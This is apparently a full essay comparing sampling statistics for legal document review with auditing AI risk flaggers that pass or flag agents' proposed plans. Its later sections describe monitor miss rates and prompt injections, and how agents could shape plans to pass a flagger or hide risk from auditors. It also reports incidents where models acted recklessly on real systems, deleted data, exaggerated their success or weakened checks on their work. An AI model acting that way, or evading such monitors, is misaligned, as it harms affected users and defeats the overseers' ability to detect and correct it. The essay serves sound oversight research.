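The second reason seems a sound application of the rule, because a count of documents going into a review is a poor guide to how many relevant ones it will miss. But the usual argument about cost hardly applies to this request. LinkedIn was already paying people to check samples from every category, including the documents aiR rejected, so it would have the numbers for an elusion estimate anyway. Sending three figures to the plaintiffs would have cost almost nothing. The main expense would have come later, if the plaintiffs had used the figures to start another dispute.

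DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept a language model's final calls on relevance. Nobody disputed that point, so "accept" overstates what the court did. ComplexDiscovery names Andrew Peck, the retired judge from *Da Silva Moore*, as one of the analysis's two writers. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the ruling because the firm sees a language model as just another tool in a familiar process. That describes the workflow fairly, but lawyers have less experience of how these models fail, which seems a reason to want the figures more.

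The order binds no other court. According to ComplexDiscovery, commentators had reported no further ruling on the search strings by early August. ComplexDiscovery also describes a more cautious decision from December 2025, by a British tribunal in *Gormsen v. Meta*. The tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. It considered the technology an appropriate supplement to human review, with rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle a case that complex.

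### FTC v. Uber

Two days after Beeler signed her order, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same district, let a requesting party see the details of a search. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, claims that Uber tricks customers into joining its paid subscription service (Atkins, 2026, *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*).

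Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% finished. The FTC estimated from this that the total would be 72,000, which it called "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied that the 25% excluded Slack messages and that the total would probably be about 156,000. The two sides also disagreed about why Uber's reviewers were marking only 10% of documents as relevant. Uber said its broad search terms brought in a lot of irrelevant material. The FTC suspected that the reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

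The FTC asked Judge Hixson to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%. He refused because Uber's deadline was 11 days away, according to the ruling quoted at length in eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He did not decide that 75% was enough, so citing the case as approval of that figure would be a mistake.

He did grant the FTC's other request, ordering Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant in the initial seed set, excluding privileged ones. If the FTC found that the reviewers had trained the software badly, the court could order Uber to retrain it.

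Uber objected that its training documents were work product because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson answered that the documents its lawyers had marked as relevant would reveal just as much, so by this logic nobody would ever have to produce anything. The 2017 ruling that Uber cited, *Winfield v. City of New York*, had itself ordered a sample of 300 documents. A better objection, which Hixson's answer doesn't address, would have been that Rule 26 doesn't entitle the FTC to irrelevant documents. But a sample of 300 is a small intrusion, and without it nobody outside Uber could check whether the documents Uber called irrelevant really were.

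A sample of this size is large enough to answer the question he had in mind. Suppose Uber's reviewers accept 100 of every 1,000 documents and reject 900. If 5% of the rejected documents are relevant, the reviewers are missing 45 for every 100 they accept, and the FTC should find about 15 relevant documents in its sample. If it finds none, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected documents in the seed set are relevant. If the FTC's suspicion were right, the reviewers' mistakes would be common enough to show up in the sample, unlike relevant documents in a typical discard pile.

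However, the sample can't show what the software missed. It contains only documents that people had read, so it excludes any relevant email that the software ranked at the bottom. Uber had suggested drawing the 300 from the model's output, which might have come closer to an elusion sample, but Hixson preferred the seed set. The FTC wanted to see whether the problem had been there from the start, and Uber could deliver the seed-set sample by July 10, before the search was finished.

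### Why the two orders differ

Both requesting parties thought that a search had found too little, but neither could prove it. Beeler treated the lack of proof as a reason to refuse. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data" and ordered Uber to provide some.

Differences between the cases partly explain this. The FTC was challenging an actual production and had a relevance rate of 10% that both sides accepted, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs pointed only to the size of the collection. In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) stress that Beeler had an agreed protocol to apply and limited LinkedIn's duties to its terms. They expect courts to reach different conclusions where no protocol exists, and they note that earlier TAR rulings were already split on how much a party must reveal.

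I doubt the facts explain all of it. Neither a relevance rate of 10% nor a collection of 204,444 documents is a specific deficiency, since each is consistent with both a good search and a bad one. Hixson seems to have asked for less evidence because the check was small and quick. That is a sensible way to apply proportionality, and it would have favoured the *Schulte* plaintiffs too, at least on the elusion estimates.

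Using a language model also changes what a requesting party can inspect. LinkedIn had no training documents, so there would have been nothing to sample under an order like Hixson's. The lawyers described what was relevant in written instructions to the model. Berman and colleagues, whose firm advises companies on such disputes, recommend treating those instructions as work product, but say it is unclear whether courts will agree. It is also unclear whether courts will order parties to disclose what the model writes. For each document, aiR produces a score, an explanation and an argument against its own answer. A requesting party might learn more from these than from a training set, since they would show why the model rejected a particular email.

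### What parties can agree to instead

Parties can avoid the rule against discovery on discovery by agreeing in advance to share the evidence. In July 2026, a week after *Schulte*, Robert Illman, a third magistrate judge in the district, approved such an agreement in *James v. Cerebras*. It gives each side most of what the LinkedIn plaintiffs had failed to get. Authors are suing Cerebras, an AI chip maker, because they believe it trained its language models on pirated books.

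In 2024, the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* disagreed before Judge Illman over whether to use recall or elusion to test a search, Sidley reports. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and OpenAI proposed 95% with a margin of five. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' proposal would require reading about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 385.

The *Cerebras* agreement has separate rules for keywords, for older TAR and for review by AI. If a party lets a language model decide what it hands over, it must do the following, according to Twigger and to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026):

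- identify the model, its version and where it runs
- disclose its instructions to the model, and any change to them within three business days
- read a random sample of the documents the model rejected, large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of two points
- report prevalence, recall, precision and elusion
- discuss the result with the other side and take corrective measures if elusion is above 3%

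A party may withhold instructions that are truly proprietary, but it must list them and let the other side's lawyers inspect them. If it filters documents by keyword before applying the model, it must say so beforehand and let the other side sample the documents the keywords removed.

Twigger is surprised that anyone agreed to this, since the rules didn't require it. Her best guess is that the lawyers wanted to avoid paying for repeated motions. Some of Cerebras's lawyers also represent OpenAI, which has lost many such disputes. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) advises a party that wants to see elusion estimates to negotiate for them at the start of the case. That is good advice for a party with something to offer in return, but the engineer has few files of her own, so the company gains little from her promise to be equally open about them.

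The 3% limit on elusion is very lax when few documents are relevant, although Twigger calls it "pretty aggressive". She also describes the sample of about 2,400 documents as demanding, and it is fairly large.

Spirit's collection shows how lax a 3% limit on elusion is. About 10,600 of its 322,000 documents were relevant. If its lawyers had read only 1,000 documents, all of them relevant, and then stopped, about 9,600 of the 321,000 unreviewed documents would have been relevant. Elusion, the relevant share of the unreviewed documents, would have been just under 3%, and recall would have been 9%. In a collection where less than 3% of documents are relevant to begin with, a random selection of documents would normally meet the limit.

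The limit appears to apply to the estimate from the sample, not to a confidence bound. With a sample of 2,400 documents, a review passes if no more than 72 (3%) are relevant. A review with a true elusion of 3.5% still has about a 10% chance of passing.

The duty to report recall partly makes up for this, because the other side would see the 9% and could complain. But in Twigger's account, only elusion above 3% requires more work. The parties could have agreed on a minimum recall, as in *Da Silva Moore*, and worked out the permitted elusion afterwards. The engineer's former employer found 8,000 relevant documents and left 900,000 documents unread. A minimum recall of 75% would allow it to miss about 2,670 relevant documents, which is an elusion of 0.3%. The 3% in the *Cerebras* agreement would allow it to miss 27,000.

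## Sampling the plans that an AI risk flagger passed

AI agents edit code, delete files and send data with little supervision, and people can't carefully check everything they propose to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and that many seem to click without reading. A risk flagger is a program that reads every plan an AI system proposes and marks the ones a person should examine. The other plans go ahead unexamined, so the flagger's owner has to estimate how many risky plans it missed, just as the company's lawyers have to estimate how many relevant documents their review missed.

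### From documents to plans

An incident from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows what a flagger should catch. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. We can call a plan risky if a person who knew the request and the facts would have stopped it. The parts of TAR then have fairly close counterparts:

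| Document review | Screening of plans |
|---|---|
| The collection | All plans proposed in some period |
| Ranking software and its cutoff | The risk flagger and its threshold |
| Relevant document | Risky plan |
| Unreviewed set | Unflagged plans |
| Recall | Share of all risky plans that the flagger marked |
| Elusion | Share of unflagged plans that are risky |
| First-pass reviewer | Person who examines the flagged plans |
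| Keyword filter before TAR | Rules that let some plans through before the flagger reads them |

Only some of these links come from published sources. Anthropic and OpenAI measure the recall of programs that screen their agents' actions, often as the false-negative rate (one minus recall). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove their results for any filter over items with a fixed label that an auditor can check. Their examples include legal discovery, compliance audits and the passages that a language model retrieves before answering a question. They don't mention plans proposed by an AI system, so applying their bounds to unflagged plans is an inference, as are the other links in the table. The bounds still hold for plans if the plans and the flagger are fixed before anyone draws the sample, and the people labeling it can tell which plans are risky.

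### One million plans

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000,000 plans in a week. The flagger marks 10,000, and people examine all of them and correctly identify 200 as risky. The 990,000 unflagged plans go ahead, and M is now the number of risky plans among them.

The owner has people examine a random sample of 300 unflagged plans, and all 300 are harmless. By the zero-count bound from the elusion sample, this guarantees very little:

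1. The 95% upper bound on elusion is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%.
2. Applied to 990,000 plans, that leaves room for about 9,800 missed risky plans.
3. Recall is therefore at least 200 / (200 + 9,800), or 2%.

A flagger that misses 49 of every 50 risky plans would still have about a 5% chance of producing this clean sample, though the actual flagger may be much better than that.

To guarantee 80% recall, the owner needs a far larger sample:

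1. With 200 risky plans found, recall is 80% if 50 are missing, so the sample has to rule out 50 or more.
2. If people examine a share f of the unflagged plans, each missed plan has a chance of 1 − f of staying out of the sample. All 50 stay out with a probability of about (1 − f)^50.
3. This probability falls to 5% when f is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.
4. 5.8% of 990,000 is about 57,600 plans, and all of them have to be harmless.

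That is nearly six times as many plans as the flagger marked. If each takes five minutes to examine, the sample takes about 4,800 hours and the flagged plans about 830. The same calculation gives the sample for other targets:

| Guaranteed recall | Missed plans to rule out | Unflagged plans to examine, all harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 1,800 or more | about 1,600 |
| Over 50% | 200 or more | about 14,700 |
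| Over 80% | 50 or more | about 57,600 |
| Over 90% | 23 or more | about 121,000 |
| Over 95% | 11 or more | about 236,000 |

This is an accept-on-zero test, so even a good flagger could easily fail it. If the flagger had missed 20 risky plans, its recall would be 91%, but the sample of 57,600 would contain at least one of them about 70% of the time. If the sample contained exactly one, the upper bound on misses would rise to 79 and guaranteed recall would fall to 72%.

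The engineer's former employer needed much smaller samples because its search had found 8,000 relevant documents, so it could miss 2,000 and still have 80% recall. For a given recall target, the sample size depends mainly on the ratio of unflagged plans to risky plans found, which is 4,950 to 1 here.

This suggests that the owner could easily save work by sampling several weeks of plans together. Over ten such weeks, the system would propose 10 million plans and people would find 2,000 risky ones. Ruling out 500 misses among the 9.9 million unflagged plans would take about 59,100 labels, or 5,910 a week. But the owner would have to keep the same flagger and wait ten weeks for the guarantee, which would cover only the period as a whole. If 499 misses all fell in one week, recall for that week would be 29%.

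### Sampling near the threshold

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower bound on the average number of unflagged plans that any valid audit must label. For a single week, the bound is about 17,800 plans, so better sampling could save at most about two thirds of the 57,600 labels. To save more, the owner has to accept a weaker guarantee or assume something about the misses.

As with documents, sampling more heavily just below the threshold should find more misses but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the flagger gives each plan a score and leaves 990,000 plans unflagged. Of these, 40,000 are in a band just below the threshold and 950,000 score lower. The owner can get 10,000 plans labeled.

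| | Drawn evenly | 5,000 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the band examined | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| Share of the low-scoring plans examined | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Misses still possible if all 10,000 are harmless | 295 | 567 |
| Guaranteed recall | 40% | 26% |

Even if people examined the whole band, they would still need to examine about 55,200 low-scoring plans to rule out 50 misses there. If they skipped the low-scoring plans, they could guarantee almost nothing about the number of misses.

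But the split sample is much better at finding misses. If the flagger has missed 40 risky plans and 30 of them are in the band, the split sample will contain about four misses, while the even sample has a two in three chance of containing none. An owner who wants examples for improving the flagger should sample near the threshold, then test the improved flagger on a new even sample.

### Planting known risky plans

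The owner could also slip risky plans in among the plans the flagger reviews and count how many it marks. This takes little work. If the flagger marks all of 14 planted plans, the owner can be 95% confident that it catches at least 80% of such plans, by the same arithmetic as in Lewis and colleagues' stopping rule.

This guarantee applies only to "such plans". Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the known risky items used to estimate recall to be a random draw from all the risky items, which rules out copies of the 200 plans that the flagger has already marked. If the owner invents the planted plans, the test covers only the dangers the owner thought of. Suppose half of the real risky plans resemble the planted ones, and the flagger catches 95% of those but only 10% of the other half. Its recall is about 53%, but the test will estimate it at about 95%.

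Rewording the planted plans helps a little. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test in which the auditor declares in advance how to vary known items, for example by paraphrasing them, and then bounds how often the variants go undetected. The bound covers only the declared kinds of variation, and the original items must still be drawn at random.

### Published miss rates

Several companies and researchers have published miss rates for deployed classifiers that screen AI agents' actions. Most of the dangerous cases used to measure these rates were planted or invented. The rates are for single actions, such as one command, so they may not hold for whole plans. The classifiers also usually block an action instead of passing it to a person.

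The best-documented AI risk flagger is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic tested it on real and synthetic cases, and in 2026 added a study with paid testers and attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it independently on tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

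| Classifier | Dangerous cases | How the cases were found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Employees denied them, or later flags | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 attempts to leak data | Generated for the test | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands | Planted in a coding study | 11% |
| Auto mode | Apollo's attacks (number not published) | Inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after changes |
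| Auto mode | 142 actions on ambiguous tasks | Labels on every action that changed something | 81% |
| Codex Auto-review | Overeager actions (number not published) | Synthetic | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Prompt injections (number not published) | Synthetic | 0.7% |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent reads.

Auto mode's miss rate ranges from 5.7% to 81%, depending largely on which cases it is tested on. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Anthropic likewise warns against treating the 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks as the rate on real traffic.

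Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most realistic figure in the table. But it is imprecise, because 17% of 52 overeager actions is about nine, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. A bigger problem is that Anthropic found each of the 52 through an employee's denial or a later flag, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

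Anthropic also ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but it reports only a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. It could have used the same actions for an elusion sample. If people had examined the roughly 9,960 actions the classifier allowed and found them all harmless, they could have concluded that at most about 0.03% of allowed actions were dangerous.

A later comparison uses real sessions, but only ones that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged. Among these, 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of manually approved sessions. This is some evidence in favour of auto mode, but it can't be used to estimate the harm in sessions the pipeline didn't flag.

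Ji and colleagues labeled the actions that auto mode allowed, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the counts. Auto mode blocked 27 dangerous actions and allowed 115 dangerous and 89 harmless ones, so 56% of the allowed actions were dangerous. This elusion rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt the agent into overstepping.

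In their study, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because auto mode allows file edits inside the user's project without a check. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it checked. Counting the unchecked edits, the miss rate was 81%. A company loses relevant documents in the same way when it filters by keyword before TAR. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stay inside a restricted area and get no review. Auto-review checks only the other 720, of which it denies seven, so its recall figures do not cover harm inside the restricted area.

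Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The same scarcity makes an elusion sample so large. The paper's figures also depend on whose labels are used. The 0.7% covers three kinds of attack, and adding destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review mostly allowed the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of those "misses" are disagreements about what counts as dangerous.

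The miss rate also depends on how many false alarms the owner will accept. Auto mode's quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which rechecks what the first one flags, cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. For a million harmless plans, false alarms would fall from 85,000 to 4,000. OpenAI made a similar choice for its automated code reviewer, accepting modestly lower recall because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

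### Comparing two flaggers

A second flagger can reveal some of what the first one missed. Suppose people also examine everything that flagger B marks. Of the 200 risky plans that flagger A found, B marks 150, and it finds 30 that A missed. If the two make their mistakes independently, the number that both missed is about

(found only by A × found only by B) / found by both = 50 × 30 / 150 = 10.

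A would then have missed 40 in total, and its recall would be 83%. This method applies the overlap idea behind Chao's estimator to two programs. It requires labels only for B's extra flags, which could number a few thousand.

The weak point is the assumption of independence, which can be tested with data from Anthropic's coding study. The researchers replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 sessions with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what the study measured. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

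Suppose we didn't know how many commands the researchers had planted. The formula would estimate that auto mode and the testers both missed 800 × 6 / 137, or about 35, when the true number is 110. Auto mode's estimated recall would be 96% instead of 89%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise. The same effect could make the 17% from Anthropic's real cases too low, since those cases depend on someone noticing them.

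Two programs trained on similar data may miss even more of the same risky plans than a program and a person would. Comparing the programs can therefore set a maximum for recall but no minimum. Once people have confirmed the 30 risky plans that A missed, A's recall is at most 200 / 230, or 87%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to calculate the benefit of running both flaggers. The share of risky plans that both miss is

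(1 − A's recall) × (1 − share of A's misses that B catches).

Suppose A and B each catch 80% of risky plans when tested alone. If B catches just 30% of the risky plans that A misses, 14% of all risky plans escape both. Only 4% would escape if B still caught 80% of the ones A misses.

### A stronger model as the first auditor

The owner could have a stronger model label the 57,600 sampled plans and have people check some of the labels. Suppose the model labels every plan harmless, and people check 300 of the labels and agree with all of them. With only 300 human checks, the owner would seem to have shown that all 57,600 plans are harmless.

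Using the model does not change the guarantee. The 300 plans that people checked are a random sample of the unflagged plans, so there could still be about 9,800 missed risky plans, and guaranteed recall is still 2%. The lower bound of 17,800 also still applies, because it is a count of correct labels, and the model's verdicts are only another score computed from the text of the plans.

The owner can conclude more from the model's results by assuming that it recognises at least a certain share of the risky plans. If that share is 75%, the sensitivity correction used for human reviewers raises the bound on misses from 50 to about 67, so recall is at least 75%. But the model has to recognise that share of the risky plans that the flagger missed, which may be harder to recognise than the others. To show this with 95% confidence, the owner would need a random sample of 11 such plans, and the model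 would have to recognise all of them. If the flagger had missed 50, people would have to examine about 218,000 unflagged plans to find 11. Planted plans would take less work but have the limits described above.

A model auditor is more useful for finding misses than for certifying that there are few. It could check all 990,000 unflagged plans, and people could then review those it marks as risky. At auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4%, that would be about 4,000 plans. If the flagger had missed 40 risky plans and the auditor caught 35 of them, the total found would rise to 235. An 80% guarantee for the two programs together would still require a fresh random sample of about 48,800 of the remaining plans.

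The auditor will find more if it has evidence that the flagger lacked. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command, so a program that reads only those can't tell the two apart. When they ran auto mode with a different agent and classifier model from Anthropic's, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That share fell to 6.9% when they replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the same model a report of what changed.

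These are rates of harmful outcomes, not of missed actions, and the researchers were testing their own system. The comparison is still informative because the model was the same both times. In another of their tests, a model blocked 62% of the harmless twins when it judged the commands from the conversation alone, and 1% when it also had the report. A model auditor without such a report could leave people with many false alarms to examine. If an unflagged plan has already run, the owner could give the auditor a record of what the plan did.

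## Where plans differ from documents

The sample sizes for unflagged plans depend on assumptions that hold better for documents than for plans. The most basic assumption is that a person can tell whether a plan is risky by examining it.

### Judging a plan from its text

A lawyer can usually judge a document by reading it, though lawyers disagree about borderline cases. What anyone later does with an email about the engineer's dismissal doesn't change its subject. The risk of a plan, however, often depends on facts outside it. Deleting old branches of code is harmless if nobody needs them and a backup exists, but a reader can't learn either fact from the plan.

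Four security incidents that Anthropic analysed in 2026 are an extreme example. Claude models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model's malicious software package ended up on 15 real systems outside the exercise. An auditor who saw only the instructions and the list of actions could easily have called it harmless, because the task called for an attack.

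The transcripts contained considerable evidence that the systems were real, so a careful reader had a chance of judging them correctly. But even Anthropic changed its interpretation. In July, it described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures. After rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts and studying their internal activity, it concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had acted recklessly. Few auditors could spend as long on one plan as that analysis required.

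People agree more readily about test cases. Four test sets for AI agents, *LPS-Bench* (2026), *AgentBoundary* (2026), *AURA-Eval* (2026) and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), report how often people independently gave a case the same safety label.

| Test | What people labelled | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | 216 agent runs, two people, with a written safety criterion for each case | 97% |
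| *AgentBoundary* | Risk of an agent's tool use, on a scale from 0 to 3 | 91.5% |
| *AURA-Eval* | 84 actions, three people | 83% (all three agreed) |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 160 agent runs, two people for each | 80% |

The written criteria probably explain part of the gap between the top and bottom rows, although the tasks differed too. Agreeing on criteria beforehand is a sensible remedy, but nobody can write separate criteria for each of a million plans.

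Some plans will stay unclear anyway. *AURA-Eval* dropped four of its 251 sampled items because the scenario was ambiguous and contained no clear user request. An auditor of real plans can't drop the ambiguous ones, because the bound has to cover them. If auditors can't settle one plan in 1,000, those plans represent about 990 of the 990,000 unflagged ones in the earlier example. If the owner counts them as risky to be safe, a flagger that found 200 risky plans could have a recall of only 17%, before any allowance for sampling error.

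In *AgentBoundary*, two people gave the same risk score 91.5% of the time, and scores within one point of each other 91.7% of the time. So when they disagreed, their scores were nearly always at least two points apart on a four-point scale.

A language model agrees with a person about as often as another person does. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, a person's label matched GPT-5.4's in 78% of comparisons, while two people's labels matched in 80%. But when both people agreed, the model's label differed from theirs 15% of the time.

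None of this proves that the labels were right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested people's judgments against known answers. Twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed answers an agent had found on the web, along with its screenshots and a record of its steps. Half of the answers were wrong. People judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard display and 77% with an improved one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were more confident in those mistakes with the improved display.

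If auditors recognised only 13 in every 24 risky plans, finding none in a sample of 57,600 unflagged plans would guarantee a recall of about 68% instead of 80%. This is a rough estimate at best, because wrong answers to web questions aren't risky plans and twelve people is a small group.

The agent's own record can mislead people too. In an earlier part of the same research, a participant ordering pizza believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, although the browser showed two. Other faults are omissions. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that read a list of existing reviews but never used it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. People had difficulty spotting this in the finished spreadsheet, but a diagram of the agent's workflow showed the missing link between the steps.

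A plan has no output to check until it runs. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people working with agents on everyday tasks, cautions that plausible plans may mislead users and that its participants may have overlooked wrong steps that looked convincing.

The owner can give auditors a report of what each plan changes when it runs in an isolated copy, as Wu and colleagues did for their classifier. But the copy can't show effects outside it, such as how a customer reacts to an email.

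### Batches that keep changing

The company's million documents stay the same while its lawyers sample them, so a correct bound on the number of relevant documents missed stays correct for that collection. But an AI system proposes a new batch of plans every week. Its developer may replace the model, users may give it new tasks, and the owner may adjust the flagger.

Changing the model can make a large difference. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. An audit of the older model's plans would therefore be out of date, even though the newer models did better. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed four companies' internal agents early in 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*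 (2026), METR expected the risks to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the process late in the year.

Suppose the owner audits the unflagged plans every week for a year, each time with 95% confidence. In the long run, no more than about one bound in 20 will be wrong, even if the model and the flagger change between audits, but the owner won't know which ones. To claim with 95% confidence that all 52 bounds are right, the owner can divide the 5% risk by 52. Each clean sample then has to contain about 128,000 plans instead of 57,600.

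The one-in-20 error rate applies to all the audits together, not just those with clean samples. If the flagger missed 50 risky plans every week, two or three of the year's 52 samples would probably still be clean by luck, and the owner would wrongly conclude that fewer than 50 were missed in those weeks. If the owner published only the clean weeks, every published result would be wrong.

No number of past audits can guarantee next week's results unless next week's plans resemble the earlier ones. A small weekly sample can help the owner notice a change. Suppose people examine 1% of the unflagged plans each week, or 9,900. If the number of misses jumps from 20 to 200 a week, the sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one in the first bad week. If it rises only to 50, the chance is 39%, compared with 18% at 20 misses, so the owner may not notice for some time.

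Researchers have started to look for such changes in real use. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, they built automated judges and ran them on 8,600 real transcripts, partly to monitor whether misbehaviour was becoming more or less common. The judges looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. If the judge changes too, an apparent rise in misbehaviour could mean only that the new judge notices more. The owner can check by running the new judge on old transcripts, if somebody has kept them.

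A sample also can't include anything missing from the list it is drawn from. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's safety classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges through that access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so a sample drawn from the classifiers' logs would have missed all of these conversations. The same problem applies to plans, so the owner of a flagger should sample from a separate record of everything the AI system did, including whatever never reached the flagger.

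### Plans written with the flagger in view

Most of the company's employees never thought about how software would rank their emails. But an AI system may come to propose the kinds of plan that a flagger passes, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. This could happen if its developer trained it on tasks in which flagged plans failed.

A random sample is still valid in that case. If the owner records the plans first and then draws random numbers, nothing about a plan can affect its chance of selection, whatever its author intended. The author might behave differently after learning about the audit, but only in later batches. Planted tests and comparisons between two flaggers are more vulnerable because they depend on assumptions about which plans the flagger misses.

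The record itself has to be reliable. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical, because the AI systems could cover up misbehaviour.

The weak point is the labelling, because an auditor will label a plan harmless if it looks harmless, however it was sampled. Suppose auditors recognise every ordinary risky plan but none whose risk is hidden from them. A clean sample of 57,600 would rule out 50 ordinary misses, but it wouldn't limit how many hidden ones there could be, and neither would a larger sample. Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts can reveal some hidden risks, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent records of what a plan changed are more reliable, but they cover only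 effects that have already happened and that somebody thought to record.

### Weighing misses as well as counting them

If the company overlooks an email, it can usually hand it over later, which is partly why 80% recall can be proportionate in a lawsuit. The parties normally have months to find the email, but if it turns up after the trial, the harm can be permanent. An unflagged plan goes ahead at once and may do its damage before any audit begins.

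In one of the incidents Anthropic described, a model downloaded user data from a real company in bulk and deleted records. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known went undetected for roughly three months. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January.

One remedy is to check actions before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its test environments that blocks a flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person. Plans that the classifier fails to flag still run. Examining a random 5.8% of unflagged plans before they run would, on average, stop at most 5.8% of those it should have flagged. Stopping too many plans can also do harm. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors that must decide, before each irreversible action, whether to let an agent proceed, and it penalizes both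 missed mistakes and harmful interventions.

Recall counts a deleted draft and a deleted customer database as one miss each. Suppose an AI system proposes 250 risky plans in a week. The damage from 240 of them would take an hour each to repair, and the damage from the other ten would take 1,000 hours each. Recall weighted by severity is

total severity of the risky plans caught / total severity of all risky plans.

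Two flaggers could then compare like this:

| | Flagger X | Flagger Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minor plans caught | 200 of 240 | 140 of 240 |
| Severe plans caught | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ordinary recall | 80% | 60% |
| Damage from missed plans | 10,040 hours | 100 hours |
| Recall weighted by severity | 2% | 99% |

Flagger X would meet the customary standard for a document search and is nearly useless here.

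Sampling can't easily guarantee a limit on the weighted figure. A clean sample of 57,600 plans rules out 50 misses but not 49. If each miss could cause 1,000 hours of damage, the total could still be as high as 49,000 hours. The sample can't limit the total at all if a single plan can do unlimited harm. As with the single missing memo, ruling out even one severe miss would mean examining about 95% of the unflagged plans.

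A better approach is to sort plans by what they could do before asking whether they are risky. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged plans can delete data, spend money or do something else that can't be undone. Examining all of them before they run would take about 1,700 hours at five minutes each, roughly a third of the time needed for the sample of 57,600. The owner could then accept a weaker guarantee for the rest. But this sorting is another filter, and it can miss irreversible plans. For example, saving a file looks reversible, but it isn't if another program publishes everything in that folder.

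OpenAI already separates some of its results by severity. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor. The flag counts leave out any severe action that the monitor missed.

### Who draws the sample

The engineer has a strong reason to look for gaps in what the company hands over, and if she makes a good enough case, a judge can order a sample. A developer that audits its own flagger can draw and label the sample itself, then decide whether to publish the result.

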